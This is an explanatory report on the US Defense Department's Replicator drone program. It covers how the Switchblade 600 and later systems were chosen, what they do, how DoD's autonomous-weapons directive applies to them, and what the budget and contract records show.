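# The first systems chosen for the Pentagon's Replicator program, including the Switchblade 600

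## What Replicator was and how its first systems were chosen

Replicator was a US Department of Defense (DoD) effort to give troops thousands of cheap uncrewed aircraft, boats and other vehicles within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary and the department's second-ranking official, announced it on 28 August 2023 at a defense-industry conference in Washington, which made August 2025 the deadline. Hicks wanted to offset what she called China's biggest advantage, mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people. DoD officials gave the target only as "multiple thousands" of systems across several domains, such as air and sea, and kept the exact number classified.

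The systems had to be "attritable", a Pentagon word for equipment cheap enough that commanders can accept losing a lot of it. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that spreading combat power over many inexpensive vehicles gives an enemy more targets to find and hit, and may force it to fire interceptor missiles that cost more than the drones they destroy. DoD officials presented these systems as a supplement to aircraft carriers and other expensive equipment, which they had no plans to give up.

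DoD chose the systems for Replicator 1 in two groups, or tranches. Hicks approved the first tranche (Replicator 1.1) in December 2023, and DoD disclosed part of it on 6 May 2024. The only product it named that day was the Switchblade 600, from the California company AeroVironment. The Switchblade is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area until its operator finds a target, then destroys the target by crashing into it. DoD disclosed part of the second tranche (Replicator 1.2) in November 2024. That tranche includes several drones that are often listed with the Switchblade. Replicator 2 is a later, separate effort to defend against small drones.

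### From a Pacific request to a shortlist

The fullest account of the selection is *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history published in June 2026 by Hicks and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman, who have a stake in how the selection looks. By their account, the idea began in June 2023 and did not initially involve drones. The plan, which Hicks's office called "The Thing," was to choose one urgent military need, make the department's leaders meet it quickly, and use the result to show that the Pentagon could move faster in general.

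Hicks settled on uncrewed systems because she thought the armed services had neglected them for decades. Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters responsible for any war with China, had also recently told her how such systems could help it. It had put them at the top of the list of what it wanted the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the DoD office for buying commercial technology, to speed up. The Washington Times (2025), which interviewed a dozen officials and industry leaders, was also told that the program's military goals came out of direct work with the command.

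Before the launch, a small group checked whether the department's current or proposed budgets already included enough suitable systems. They concluded that there was enough to build on, and their analysis produced the "multiple thousands" figure, but they did not pick any systems. Hicks announced the quantity and deadline before the systems were chosen, having kept the plan from most of the department so that nobody could weaken it. The deadline left her little choice but to use existing programs, and a little over a week later she told another audience that DoD was looking for ones it could scale up, as reported in Defense Daily's *Replicator Initiative To Field Thousands Of Drones Won't Need New Funding*.

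Two committees then did the work. Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, chaired the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group, which met every quarter. Its members included the civilian heads of the services and the combatant commanders, who lead US forces in each region. Below it, DIU's director, Doug Beck, a former Apple executive, led a working group that met about once a month. Hicks called DIU's part the "engine room". DIU's staff brought the other offices together, matched proposals to needs and tracked down obstacles, while the services kept control of their own programs.

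DIU laid out the sequence on 30 November 2023 in *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023):

1. Work with Indo-Pacific Command to pin down the missions that cheap autonomous systems could take on.
2. Survey what the services already had under way, and nominate the systems that best fit those missions.
3. Evaluate the nominees "against a set of criteria" and decide which to accelerate first.

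At the Pentagon, confirming a need and choosing something to meet it can normally take one to two years, because each office waits for the last one to finish. The Replicator staff had from late September, when the steering group first met, until its December meeting, so they ran the steps at the same time. Hicks later gave the example of confirming a need on a secure call with everyone involved, instead of passing a memo from a combatant command to the Joint Staff and then to a service. Meanwhile, other staff estimated how many units each production line could make and at what price, and looked for existing contracts they could use.

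*Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025), a Harvard master's project that draws on 29 interviews, found that Hicks skipped the formal requirements process when she launched the program. DIU later asked the Joint Staff to find existing requirements that Replicator could claim to meet. Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, one of whom had worked for DIU's deputy director the summer before, consider this common practice and see little downside when the product is commercial and already exists. They may be right, but the practice makes a validated requirement rather weak evidence that anyone had compared a given drone with its alternatives.

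On 21 November, Hicks told reporters that she would have the first candidates within three weeks and that they should not expect a big unveiling (Roque, *Pentagon to pick first Replicator drone tranche by mid-December, though secrecy abound*). She approved the first tranche shortly before Christmas. Rosenberg, in *First Replicator unmanned systems delivered to US armed forces*, also gives December 2023 for the approval, citing officials' occasional public statements. Hicks sent some of the nominations back for more development and analysis, and these ended up in the second tranche.

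DoD published no scoring criteria. The nearest thing is a passage in its fiscal year 2025 budget request, quoted by Haley and colleagues, that gives three broad tests for the first tranche. A system had to meet a need that combatant commanders had identified, be technically mature or able to mature in time, and have a path to production at scale. These tests are sensible but too general for an outsider to work out why DoD chose one drone over another.

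### Why the Army came out ahead

Six weeks before DoD named any system, the Army's acquisition chief, Doug Bush, told a Washington conference that the Pentagon had picked one the Army had proposed. Albon (2024), in *First round of Replicator to heavily feature Army systems, Bush says*, reported that he called the Army the "biggest player" in the first tranche, or "the biggest participant" in the article's fuller quotation. Bush added that he meant the quantity of units, so the Army may not have received the most money or the most kinds of system.

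Bush would not name the system, but the trade outlet DefenseScoop had reported in February that the Army had put forward the Switchblade 600. On the same panel, General James Slife, the Air Force's vice chief, explained his service's absence by saying that it had good candidates coming but they were less mature than the Army's.

The first systems were therefore chosen mostly for their maturity. Haley and colleagues add that the Army was already using the Switchblade and that its leaders wanted more after seeing it used in Ukraine. They also say the choices helped politically, because the services resisted Replicator most when they learned they would pay for much of it, and DIU eased that resistance by choosing systems that supported the services' own plans. One former official told them that Replicator had taken "autonomy orphans", projects that each service ranked below its ships or jets,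 and turned them into winners.

This result is slightly odd for a program with a Pacific customer. The selection rule favored finished products, and in late 2023 the Army had the most of them. Those products were not necessarily what an admiral planning for a war across thousands of miles of ocean would have requested. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service was still asking whether the chosen systems can operate at the ranges the Indo-Pacific requires.

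### Products to scale and bets on new ones

Aditi Kumar became DIU's principal deputy director in the autumn of 2023 and helped run Replicator until early 2025. At a think-tank panel in August 2025, she said that some of the money went to systems "already in the pipeline" that manufacturers could scale quickly, and the rest to novel systems that might not work out (Brookings, *Replicator and Beyond*, 2025).

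Kumar put the Switchblade 600 among the systems ready to scale. Ukrainian forces were using it, so its makers could apply lessons from the battlefield to the next units they built. She also recalled, with some hesitation, that production was still in single digits at the time. If that is right, "ready to scale" meant a finished design and a working production line, and the scaling had hardly begun.

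With the bets, Kumar wanted instead to bring more companies into the business, and a new company needs an order before it can build a factory. She accepted that such firms might not reach hundreds or thousands of units within two years. She also saw that this was awkward, since Hicks had publicly promised thousands and the money spent on these riskier firms could have bought systems that would count toward that total.

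T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed Replicator 1 at DIU until the summer of 2025, told the same panel as Kumar that the large majority of purchases were "done by the services with DIU involved". Kumar thought that if DIU had bought everything itself, nobody's habits would have changed.

DIU brought in newer suppliers mainly through commercial solutions openings, which are fast competitions in which companies pitch existing technology for a prototype contract. Haley and colleagues explain how one works. DIU writes a short statement of the problem, instead of the long specification used in a normal defense contract, and checks that commercial products could solve it. Companies then have about ten days to respond, in no more than five pages or fifteen slides. DIU invites the best of them to pitch in person, picks winners and negotiates. The negotiation usually takes two to three months,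 although the average had risen to more than six by fiscal year 2023 because of the number of competitions. A special legal authority lets DIU sign these agreements outside the main federal procurement rules. Officials therefore have to negotiate terms such as intellectual property rights case by case, and few have the experience to do it well.

Small drone boats were the best-documented case in the first tranche. DIU opened a competition for them on 30 January 2024 under the name PRIME, for Production-Ready, Inexpensive, Maritime Expeditionary, and more than a hundred companies applied. When the Department of Defense published *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* on 6 May 2024, it had funding for PRIME and expected to award several contracts that summer, but it had not yet chosen any winners. In that announcement, "selected" therefore referred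 to a particular product from a particular factory in the Switchblade's case, but only to a type of vehicle for at least some of the boats.

The Department of Defense (DoD) has given overall figures for the competition only once, in *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous Capabilities* (2024). Across both tranches, it had considered more than 500 companies and given contracts to more than 30, and over 50 others were subcontractors. It counted 75 percent of the contract winners as non-traditional, a legal label for firms that have not recently done defense work under the full federal cost-accounting rules. Replicator therefore reached well beyond the usual large contractors. But the figures are a poor measure of how hard it was to get into the program, because the 500 include firms that DoD looked at for software and for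 major subcontracts, DoD did not explain what "considered" involved, and outsiders cannot separate the figures by tranche.

### The dispute over the choices

On 26 September 2025, a month after the deadline, The Wall Street Journal published the most detailed criticism so far of what Replicator had bought, *U.S. Military Is Struggling to Deploy AI Weapons*. The article's unnamed sources said that three of the dozen or so systems were unfinished or existed only as concepts when DoD selected them. They said that DIU had been directed to buy drones with older technology and did not rigorously test vehicles and software before buying them. They also said that uniformed officers without technical expertise had too much sway over which drones the Pentagon bought in bulk.

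The charge that some systems were unfinished is probably true. Hicks and Sherman, who ran the program, partly concede it in a note, writing that some nominees still needed hardware or software development. One publicly documented case is the Enterprise Test Vehicle, an Air Force project that DoD included in the second tranche while four companies were still building rival prototypes. The Journal did not name its three unfinished systems, so it is unclear whether this was one of them. Its count of a dozen systems also seems to cover all of Replicator 1, so its report does not establish that anything in the first tranche was only an idea.

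Kumar disputes that this was a mistake. She told the newspaper that the team had wanted to fill gaps and create a more competitive market, scaling what it could while looking for other promising technology. On that view, a portfolio that takes some risks should include a few unfinished systems. That is reasonable, but a quarter of the list is a lot to risk when the public goal is thousands of units in two years.

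Insiders also disagree about who was to blame for the weak picks. Some told the Journal that the services had pushed for systems that were not ready, while others called the setbacks a normal part of moving fast. In one example, sources said Navy officers pressed for hundreds of small drone boats from BlackSea without understanding that they were not built for complex long-range missions in the Pacific. The Navy did not respond to the newspaper. Some of The Washington Times' sources instead blamed DIU for favoring newcomers whose products were still prototypes. Both accounts could be right about different systems. Because the services nominated systems, DIU coordinated and Hicks approved, each could blame the others.

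The complaint about older technology matters most for the Switchblade, the one first-tranche product DoD has named. According to the Journal's sources, an Army intelligence center had warned that the weapon would be vulnerable where an enemy jammed communications. AeroVironment replied that years of work in Ukraine had led to extensive improvements. The Army, however, declined to buy the newer models for Replicator because switching would have caused delays, and the program's deadline favored a finished product over waiting for a better version. If this account is accurate, it undercuts Kumar's argument for the Switchblade, that its makers could adapt it as they learned.

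The dispute over testing is partly about when it should happen. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of military spending, told Responsible Statecraft, in *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*, that the real question was how to test new technology adequately before buying it in bulk. Kumar had argued at Brookings, a month before the Journal's article, that troops and engineers learn by using the equipment, and that blowing up some boats along the way is part of testing. Haley and colleagues found that DoD had too few suitable ranges, which made it harder to verify that Replicator systems met the terms of their contracts. Regulations also restrict jamming on those ranges, so the weakness that the Army's analysts saw in the Switchblade was among the harder ones to check in the United States.

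Hicks told the Journal by email that Replicator had been on track when she left office in January 2025 and had jump-started the military's buying of autonomous systems, but she did not address the individual choices. Allen did at the August panel. "We probably didn't select the perfect systems", he said, and he thought the Army needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered for land warfare. In defense, he said that many units had started with no modern drones at all.

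## Which systems the Pentagon named and what they do

DoD named five uncrewed aircraft in its two Replicator 1 announcements. On 6 May 2024, it named AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, the only one of the five in the first tranche. It named the other four, all in the second tranche, on 13 November 2024 (Indo-Pacific Command's copy of the press release is dated 14 November).

| System | Tranche | Type and main user | Range | Endurance |
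|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 (AeroVironment) | First | Anti-armor loitering munition, Army | 40+ km in 2024, 60+ km in 2025 | 40+ minutes |
| Ghost-X (Anduril) | Second | Scouting helicopter, Army | Up to 25 km | 75 minutes |
| C-100 (Performance Drone Works) | Second | Scouting quadcopter, Army | 10 km required | Not announced |
| Altius-600 (Anduril) | Second | Loitering munition, Marine Corps | Not announced | Not announced |
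| Enterprise Test Vehicle (four competing makers) | Second | Prototype, Air Force | Not announced | Not announced |

People often list all of these systems as Replicator's first picks. One likely cause is a U.S. Army (2024) announcement that September, in which the Army chose the Ghost-X and C-100 for its frontline companies and called the purchase "Tranche 1". The label referred to the first batch of the Army's own order, which DIU was helping to fund. Two months later, the Department of Defense put both drones in Replicator's second tranche and, in the same release, described the Switchblade as part of the first.

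In May the Department of Defense said that the first tranche covered drone boats, aerial drones and counter-drone systems, but it named no specific boat or counter-drone system. It said that other maritime systems and "some" of the counter-drone systems were classified, which implies that other counter-drone systems were not. It pointed to the PRIME competition for the boats, which The War Zone described as low-cost "interceptors" that could work in swarms and at least find and shadow other vessels.

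### The Switchblade 600

The Switchblade 600 is a small electric aircraft with folding wings and a warhead, packed in a launch tube 1.5 meters long. A crew can set it up in under ten minutes and fire it from the ground, a vehicle, an aircraft or a boat. Its warhead derives from that of the Javelin, the US infantry's anti-tank missile, according to Hughes in *AeroVironment unveils Switchblade 600 loitering missile system*. It is a weapon for destroying tanks and other hard targets that the crew cannot see.

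AeroVironment's managers explained how it works to Valpolini, in *Switchblade 600, the new Medium Range Loitering Munition*, and the company's later datasheets describe much the same process:

1. The operator plans the flight on a touchscreen tablet and launches the munition.
2. Daylight and infrared cameras on a swiveling mount send live video to the tablet. The operator uses it to search the area while the munition circles at about 113 km/h.
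3. The operator taps a target on the screen. A lock-on mode then keeps the munition pointed at it, even if the target moves, and the operator can choose the angle of the dive.
4. The munition speeds up to about 185 km/h and crashes into the target.

The operator can call off the attack until the last moments before impact, which AeroVironment calls a "wave-off". The munition then flies on, and the operator can send it at the same target again or at a different one. DefenseScoop's *Army, AeroVironment ink nearly $1B contract for Switchblade killer drones* quotes the company as saying that this can happen several times in one flight. This is an advantage over a shell or an ordinary missile if, for example, a civilian walks into view. But the operator can only wave off a munition that is still in radio contact.

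The radio link also sets the weapon's normal range. When DoD picked the Switchblade, AeroVironment advertised a range of more than 40 km and an endurance of more than 40 minutes (*Switchblade 600 Datasheet*, 2024). At cruising speed, a 40 km flight takes about 21 minutes, leaving roughly 20 to find a target. Valpolini reported that the aircraft could fly about 80 km, but that going beyond 40 km required a second antenna and operator farther forward to take over control.

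AeroVironment's April 2025 datasheet, *Switchblade 600*, increased the advertised range without a handover to more than 60 km. The range with a handover was still more than 90 km, as in 2024. The weight, speed and endurance had not changed either, so the improvement probably came from the radio. Flying farther leaves less time to search. A munition that flies 60 km has only about eight of its 40 minutes left. Flying 90 km takes about 48 minutes, which is possible only if the advertised endurance of "more than 40 minutes" means at least that long.

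Published weights for the Switchblade 600 run from 33 to 120 pounds, mostly because they cover different things:

- **33 lb (15 kg):** the munition alone.
- **65 lb (29.5 kg):** the "all-up round", meaning the munition in its launch tube.
- **85 lb (39 kg):** one all-up round plus the fire control system, which is the tablet and its radio equipment.
- **120 lb (54 kg):** the whole system, as the company described it when the weapon was new.

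The last two figures are harder to reconcile, because both seem to cover a round and its controls. The munition was heavier at first, which explains part of the difference. Valpolini gave its weight as 22.7 kg, or 50 pounds, and included a long-range antenna in the total for the system. AeroVironment now sells four versions of the fire control system for different ranges, and the 85-pound figure may assume a lighter one. The War Zone's article on the May announcement paired the newer 33-pound munition with the older 120-pound total, but these figures probably describe different versions. For the version DoD chose, 33, 65 and 85 pounds are the better figures. The maker's term "man-portable" is fair for one round over a short distance, but a soldier carrying 65 pounds of munition can carry little else.

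### The second tranche

The Ghost-X and C-100 are scout drones that the Army bought for its maneuver companies, frontline units of a hundred or more soldiers, to watch an area and find targets for other weapons. The drones replace the Raven, an older AeroVironment model, and the Army wanted them to work up to 10 km from the launch site, according to Rosenberg in *US DoD announces new round of Replicator unmanned aerial vehicle selections*. Soldiers can swap the cameras and other equipment each drone carries.

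Anduril's Ghost-X looks like a miniature helicopter. At its launch in 2023, Anduril said it could fly for 75 minutes, carry 20 pounds and reach 25 km with an optional communications kit (Unmanned Systems Technology, *New Ghost UAS Variant Increases Payload Capacity & Flight Time*, 2023). More recent coverage, such as Army Recognition's *Anduril’s Ghost-X selected to enhance US Army UAS capabilities*, gives 90 minutes and 25 pounds. Performance Drone Works' C-100 is a quadcopter, and neither the Army nor DoD gave its range or endurance when announcing it. A single large rotor generally lets a drone fly longer and carry more than four small ones do, but it is mechanically more complicated (Army Recognition, *U.S. Army’s Ghost X drone blends high-tech recon with emerging Indo-Pacific deterrence*). This may be one reason the Army bought both.

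The Altius-600, also from Anduril, is the system in the second tranche most like the Switchblade, and DoD said the two complement each other. Troops can launch it from the air, land or sea. Rosenberg says it is useful for both scouting and attack, but DoD chose it as a loitering munition for Organic Precision Fires, a Marine Corps program to give small units their own way to hit targets beyond their line of sight. DoD's commitment to it was more tentative. It described the plan as "fielding and expanded experimentation", and the Marine Corps commandant, General Eric Smith, said the experiments would help shape what the program did next.

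The Enterprise Test Vehicle was the least finished of the five. Anduril, Integrated Solutions for Systems, Leidos Dynetics and Zone 5 Technologies were each building a prototype, and DoD planned to put some of them into large-scale production. The Air Force's General Slife valued the modular design because program offices could use it to try out new parts and different ways of employing weapons, a role that fits a test aircraft better than one issued to combat units. DoD said the companies would develop and demonstrate their designs "over the next year", or until November 2025, but in the same release it promised to field everything it had selected by August 2025.

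DoD also said that the second tranche included classified systems, among them low-cost long-range strike weapons and uncrewed maritime vehicles.

### Systems that DoD did not name

One of those maritime vehicles is probably Anduril's Dive-LD, a three-ton robotic submarine. Several anonymous sources told DefenseScoop that the Navy's office for advanced undersea systems had proposed it and that Pentagon leaders had picked it for the second tranche (*Second Replicator tranche to include Anduril’s autonomous underwater drones*). Anduril says the vehicle can operate for up to ten days without a crew and dive to 6,000 meters. Its uses include surveillance, mapping the seafloor and hunting mines or submarines.

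The Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it had nothing to confirm, and Anduril declined to comment. Still, the report is fairly credible because the outlet had correctly described the makeup of the first tranche before DoD announced it. DoD also later referred to secret maritime systems in the second tranche, which is consistent with the report.

The Wall Street Journal's sources linked BlackSea's drone boats to Replicator, but DoD did not mention the company or its boat, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), in either release. DefenseScoop's sources had said that the first tranche contained several types of drone boat, so the GARC could be one of them. However, DoD kept some maritime picks secret in both tranches, so the boat could also belong to the second.

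Fortem's DroneHunter, an interceptor that catches other drones, belongs to Replicator 2, the later effort against small drones. It sometimes appears on lists of the first Replicator systems, an understandable mistake because the first tranche also included counter-drone systems.

### Software to connect the drones

The November announcement also covered what DoD called "integrated enablers", software to let hundreds or thousands of drones work together. A week later DIU named seven companies that would build prototypes, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils winners of Replicator software contracts*. It had run two competitions:

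- **Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT)** was for software that divides up tasks among drones of different types. DIU chose Anduril, L3Harris Technologies and Swarm Aero from 132 companies.
- **Opportunistic, Resilient & Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology (ORIENT)** was for keeping drones in contact with their commanders when an enemy interferes with communications. DIU chose Viasat, Aalyria, Higher Ground and IoT/AI from 119 companies.

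Replicator needed this software because DoD had bought products from many companies for different services, and nobody had designed them to work together. A Ghost-X might spot a tank that a Switchblade could destroy, but without shared software, one operator has to pass the location to the other. This works with a few drones but becomes unmanageable with thousands.

Staffing is a related problem. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone takes a crew of three to six people. An army with crews this size runs out of trained people long before it runs out of cheap drones.

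DIU bought the software separately from the aircraft. Kumar wanted the government to own the architecture, the common technical rules that let one program run on many makers' drones, so that DoD could upgrade the software without replacing the hardware. Kumar also acknowledged that some drones might need hardware fixes before the software would work on them, and that there was little time for testing (Washington Technology, *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms*, 2024).

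Anduril's entry was Lattice, a platform it already sold. In a statement carried by ASDNews, *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024), the company said Lattice would coordinate thousands of Replicator systems, even without satellite navigation or reliable communications. The tests it cited were useful demonstrations but fell far short of that scale and difficulty. In a Pacific Fleet exercise, Navy operators used Lattice to connect more than a dozen uncrewed systems and data feeds. In an Army test, one soldier managed a team of drones that found and destroyed an air-defense missile site.

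CSIS found that in 2026 every drone manufacturer still shipped coordination software that worked only with its own drones, including Anduril with Lattice and AeroVironment with a rival product.

### Where a person decides to strike

DoD called Replicator's products "autonomous systems", but Hicks said they were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapon systems, a remark cited in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A drone can steer itself around an obstacle or fly home alone without being able to pick its own targets.

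The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. A weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator, even if a person is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, suggest them to the operator and steer itself into the chosen one. The operator may also choose a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but choosing all tanks of a certain model would be too broad.

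Based on published descriptions, the Switchblade 600 is semi-autonomous. A person watches the video and taps the target, while the software flies the aircraft and keeps it locked on. The Army bought the Ghost-X and C-100 for scouting, and in that role they fall outside the directive because it does not cover unarmed platforms. Arming either drone would bring it under the directive. The Ghost-X may still be more independent in flight than the Switchblade. It can navigate by camera when satellite signals fail, and according to an unnamed source in Defense One's *Newest Replicator drones proven on battlefields of Ukraine*, it can move itself out of a jammed area to keep relaying data.

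DoD's announcement did not explain how the Altius-600 or the Enterprise Test Vehicle would choose targets, so it isn't enough to categorize them. It gave no details about the classified systems.

The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person does not have to control every strike or approve each target. All weapons under the directive need realistic testing and a legal review. Most autonomous ones also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

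Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that senior review. So are some operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, drones and crewed ships against incoming weapons. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, drew a similar distinction in November 2024. He wanted systems "on full auto" against a raid of ballistic missiles but close human control over a complex attack, "because you're taking lives", Washington Technology reported. Some of the first tranche's counter-drone systems could therefore be more autonomous than the Switchblade and still not need senior review.

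The categories are harder to separate than they look, because a weapon's class depends partly on how DoD intends to use it. AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 Block 2, a newer model the company unveiled in 2025, has software that detects and classifies people, vehicles and ships by itself, but the weapon is still semi-autonomous if an operator then chooses the target. The coordination software is also hard to classify, because a program that assigns targets to a group of drones could be making the important decision even if each drone only follows instructions. CSIS wants DoD to count such software as a weapon system in its own right.

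Some of the people who ran Replicator also oversaw these questions. Hicks had signed the directive in January 2023 and, as deputy secretary, could waive the senior review for urgent military need. Admiral Grady, who co-chaired Replicator's steering group with her, was one of the three officials who had to approve an autonomous weapon. This overlap may have sped up decisions, but it left little independent oversight.

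DoD has not disclosed whether any Replicator system went through the senior review. As late as June 2026, when President Trump gave DoD 90 days to update the directive, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it had applied the rules to specific weapons. Congress should know more than the public, because DoD must report to it every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A fiscal year 2026 law also requires DoD to notify Congress of any waiver.

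## What the budget and contract records show, and the dispute over secrecy

The Department of Defense has published one firm funding figure for Replicator, about $500 million for fiscal year 2024. It asked Congress for roughly the same amount for 2025, which would bring the total to the $1 billion that Hicks gave in March 2024 and that news reports still quote. The department had only the first half when it announced the first tranche in May 2024, and in January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the second half only as a request. The $500 million was about 0.06 percent of the 2024 defense spending bill, which Defense Daily put at $824.3 billion.

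### Where the first $500 million came from

Hicks had promised to pay for Replicator without new money. Testimony published by the House Armed Services Committee quotes the pledge to use "existing funding, existing programming lines, and existing authorities" and calls this perhaps the most daunting of the program's goals. Hicks and Sherman explain that an ordinary budget request would have been too slow because the Pentagon's cycle of planning, budgeting and appropriation takes two years. Since 2011, the Pentagon had also spent a total of nearly five years under continuing resolutions, stopgap laws that largely freeze each budget line at its current level.

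DoD sought money for Replicator through reprogramming, which means moving money that Congress has already approved from one defense program to another. Large transfers need the consent of the defense committees. DoD sent Congress a spending plan and reprogramming requests for Replicator on 31 January 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Army acquisition chief hopeful that Congress will grant reprogramming request for Replicator*. The details were classified, but press reports put the amount at $300 million. Congress passed its spending act for the year in March, and the *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Ms. Granger* (Congressional Record, 2024) says the act included "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator.

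It is less clear how these sums fit together. The Congressional Research Service lists a $300 million reprogramming request for fiscal year 2023 and $200 million in 2024 appropriations. DoD instead said in its May announcement that about $300 million came from the 2024 appropriations bill, "supporting the Department's reprogramming request", and that it found the rest using existing authorities and defense-wide sources.

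A remark by Hicks may explain the difference. She said of appropriations and reprogramming, "We need one of those two pathways to move forward" (C4ISRNET, 2024). Congress may therefore have used the act to fund much of what DoD had asked to fund by reprogramming, leaving DoD to find about $200 million elsewhere. This is compatible with the Congressional Research Service's account, which says only that DoD submitted the request. The lawmakers' figure and DoD's would still differ by up to $100 million. Some of that could be in the act's classified annex, where the lawmakers told DoD to look for further direction on funding.

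The Congressional Research Service reports a concern that Replicator could take funds from Indo-Pacific Command's other priorities, such as munitions and long-range anti-ship missiles. Perez, a reporter for the trade outlet MeriTalk, wrote that the first money was reprogrammed from "under-executed accounts", meaning programs that were behind on their spending. If so, the harm to other programs was probably small, but DoD has not published a list of the programs it took the money from.

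DoD does not appear to have published a breakdown by system either. The closest it came was a mistaken line in its March 2024 budget request for DIU. The line moved $67 million to the services for Replicator systems, and DoD then deleted it. *DOD corrects Replicator inaccuracy, providing rare glimpse into budget decision process* (DiNardo, 2024) reports that, according to senior officials, someone had subtracted from the wrong starting figure, $176.3 million instead of $95.2 million. One official added that the information "wasn't appropriate for publishing in any case". The corrected DIU request did not mention Replicator.

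Hicks and Sherman wrote in 2026 that the public record suggests Replicator's funding continues. That may be true, but Perez reported that the details for fiscal year 2026 were undisclosed, so the public record gives little indication of the amount.

### Contract values that are not Replicator values

The largest dollar figure attached to the first tranche is $990 million, the ceiling of a contract that the Army awarded to AeroVironment on 26 August 2024. The ceiling is the most the Army can order over five years, and the Army commits money only as it places each order. DefenseScoop was told that the contract covers both the Switchblade 600 and the Switchblade 300, a much smaller munition that DoD did not name as a Replicator system.

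The most detailed public account of the contract is *Mistral Inc* (2024), a ruling by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional audit agency that also hears complaints about federal contracts. Army Futures Command had issued a requirement for loitering munitions for infantry brigades in December 2022, eight months before Hicks announced Replicator. The Army pursued this requirement through its Low Altitude Stalking and Strike Ordnance (LASSO) program, which it merged with Replicator in early 2024.

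The published ruling omits the quantities but lists the Army, the rest of DoD and foreign buyers as the intended recipients. Replicator therefore accounts for only part of what the Army planned to order, and $990 million greatly overstates Replicator's spending on the Switchblade.

The complaint came from Mistral, a small Maryland business that represents the drone maker UVision in the United States. Mistral objected on 6 September that the Army had given AeroVironment the contract without a competition. Roaten's *Protest holds up US Army Switchblade award* reported that the Army ordered AeroVironment to stop work. On 20 September the Army told GAO that it was overriding the pause for urgent reasons, and three days later AeroVironment disclosed that the Army had lifted the order, according to Breaking Defense (2024). The stoppage lasted a little over two weeks at most, so it can explain very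 little of any later delay.

GAO denied the protest on 13 December. A temporary law presumes certain contracts to be in the public interest, including those that build up US stocks of munitions or supply Ukraine, Taiwan or Israel. The Switchblade contract qualified, so the Army did not have to show that AeroVironment was the best or only supplier.

According to the ruling, an Army official said that Mistral could not have delivered by August 2025, but the Army had called Mistral a "viable vendor" that could meet the schedule in its own market research and had described its munition as "technically mature". GAO noted that the Army had not explained the contradiction. GAO considered the point only in deciding that Mistral was entitled to protest, and it did not compare Mistral's munition with the Switchblade. Still, the Switchblade may not have been the only finished product available. The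 Army also said that Replicator's deadline had forced it to speed up the award, so the rush to field drones probably made a competition less likely.

In February 2026, the Army placed a $186 million order under the same contract, according to AeroVironment's *AV Receives $186 Million U.S. Army Delivery Order for Next-Generation Switchblade Systems* (2026). Unlike the ceiling, this is committed money, but it probably did not come from Replicator. The Army placed the order six months after the program's deadline, and it was the Army's first purchase of the newer versions of both Switchblades. AeroVironment tied the order to the Army's own requirement.

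The Pentagon may also have bought Replicator's Switchblades under more than one contract. When the Army signed the $990 million deal, AeroVironment was already delivering Switchblades under a December 2023 contract.

The Army's budget requests for LASSO are also easy to misread, because the Army evidently wanted many more of these weapons than it had budgeted for, with or without Replicator. It requested $120.6 million in fiscal year 2025 and about $68 million in 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army FY26 UPL Table* (2025), which lists needs left out of the regular budget, includes another $406 million for LASSO in 2026, six times the regular request.

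The published figure for the Ghost-X and C-100 may be too low. The U.S. Army valued the first batch at $14.417 million in September 2024, but did not break the sum down by drone or say how many it was buying or how much DIU had contributed. Any later purchases for Replicator would add to that figure.

There appears to be no public figure for what the Marine Corps spent on the Altius-600 under Replicator.

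### An estimate for the Switchblade

General James Mingus, the Army's vice chief of staff, told a House subcommittee in June 2024 that the Army planned to buy and field more than 1,000 Switchblade 600s for Replicator over the next year, according to Defense Daily's *Army Plans To Field More Than 1,000 Switchblade 600 Attack Drones*. His disclosure allows a rough cost estimate. At a commonly quoted price of about $100,000 each, 1,000 Switchblades would cost $100 million, a fifth of one year's Replicator funding.

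The price is the weakest part of this estimate, and the Army's later budget suggests that the full cost was higher. DefenseScoop's *Army's fiscal 2026 budget proposal aims to equip infantry brigades* reports that the $68 million request for LASSO covered 294 rounds, 98 fire control units and other items. That is about $231,000 per round with everything included, or about $694,000 for each set of three rounds and one fire control unit. In the same budget, the Army also requested nearly $13 million for 19 more "production systems", or about $684,000 each. The two figures are close, so a "system" is probably one such set.

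| Assumed cost per round | Cost of 1,000 rounds | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (commonly quoted price) | $100 million | 20% |
| $231,000 (2026 request, all items) | $231 million | 46% |

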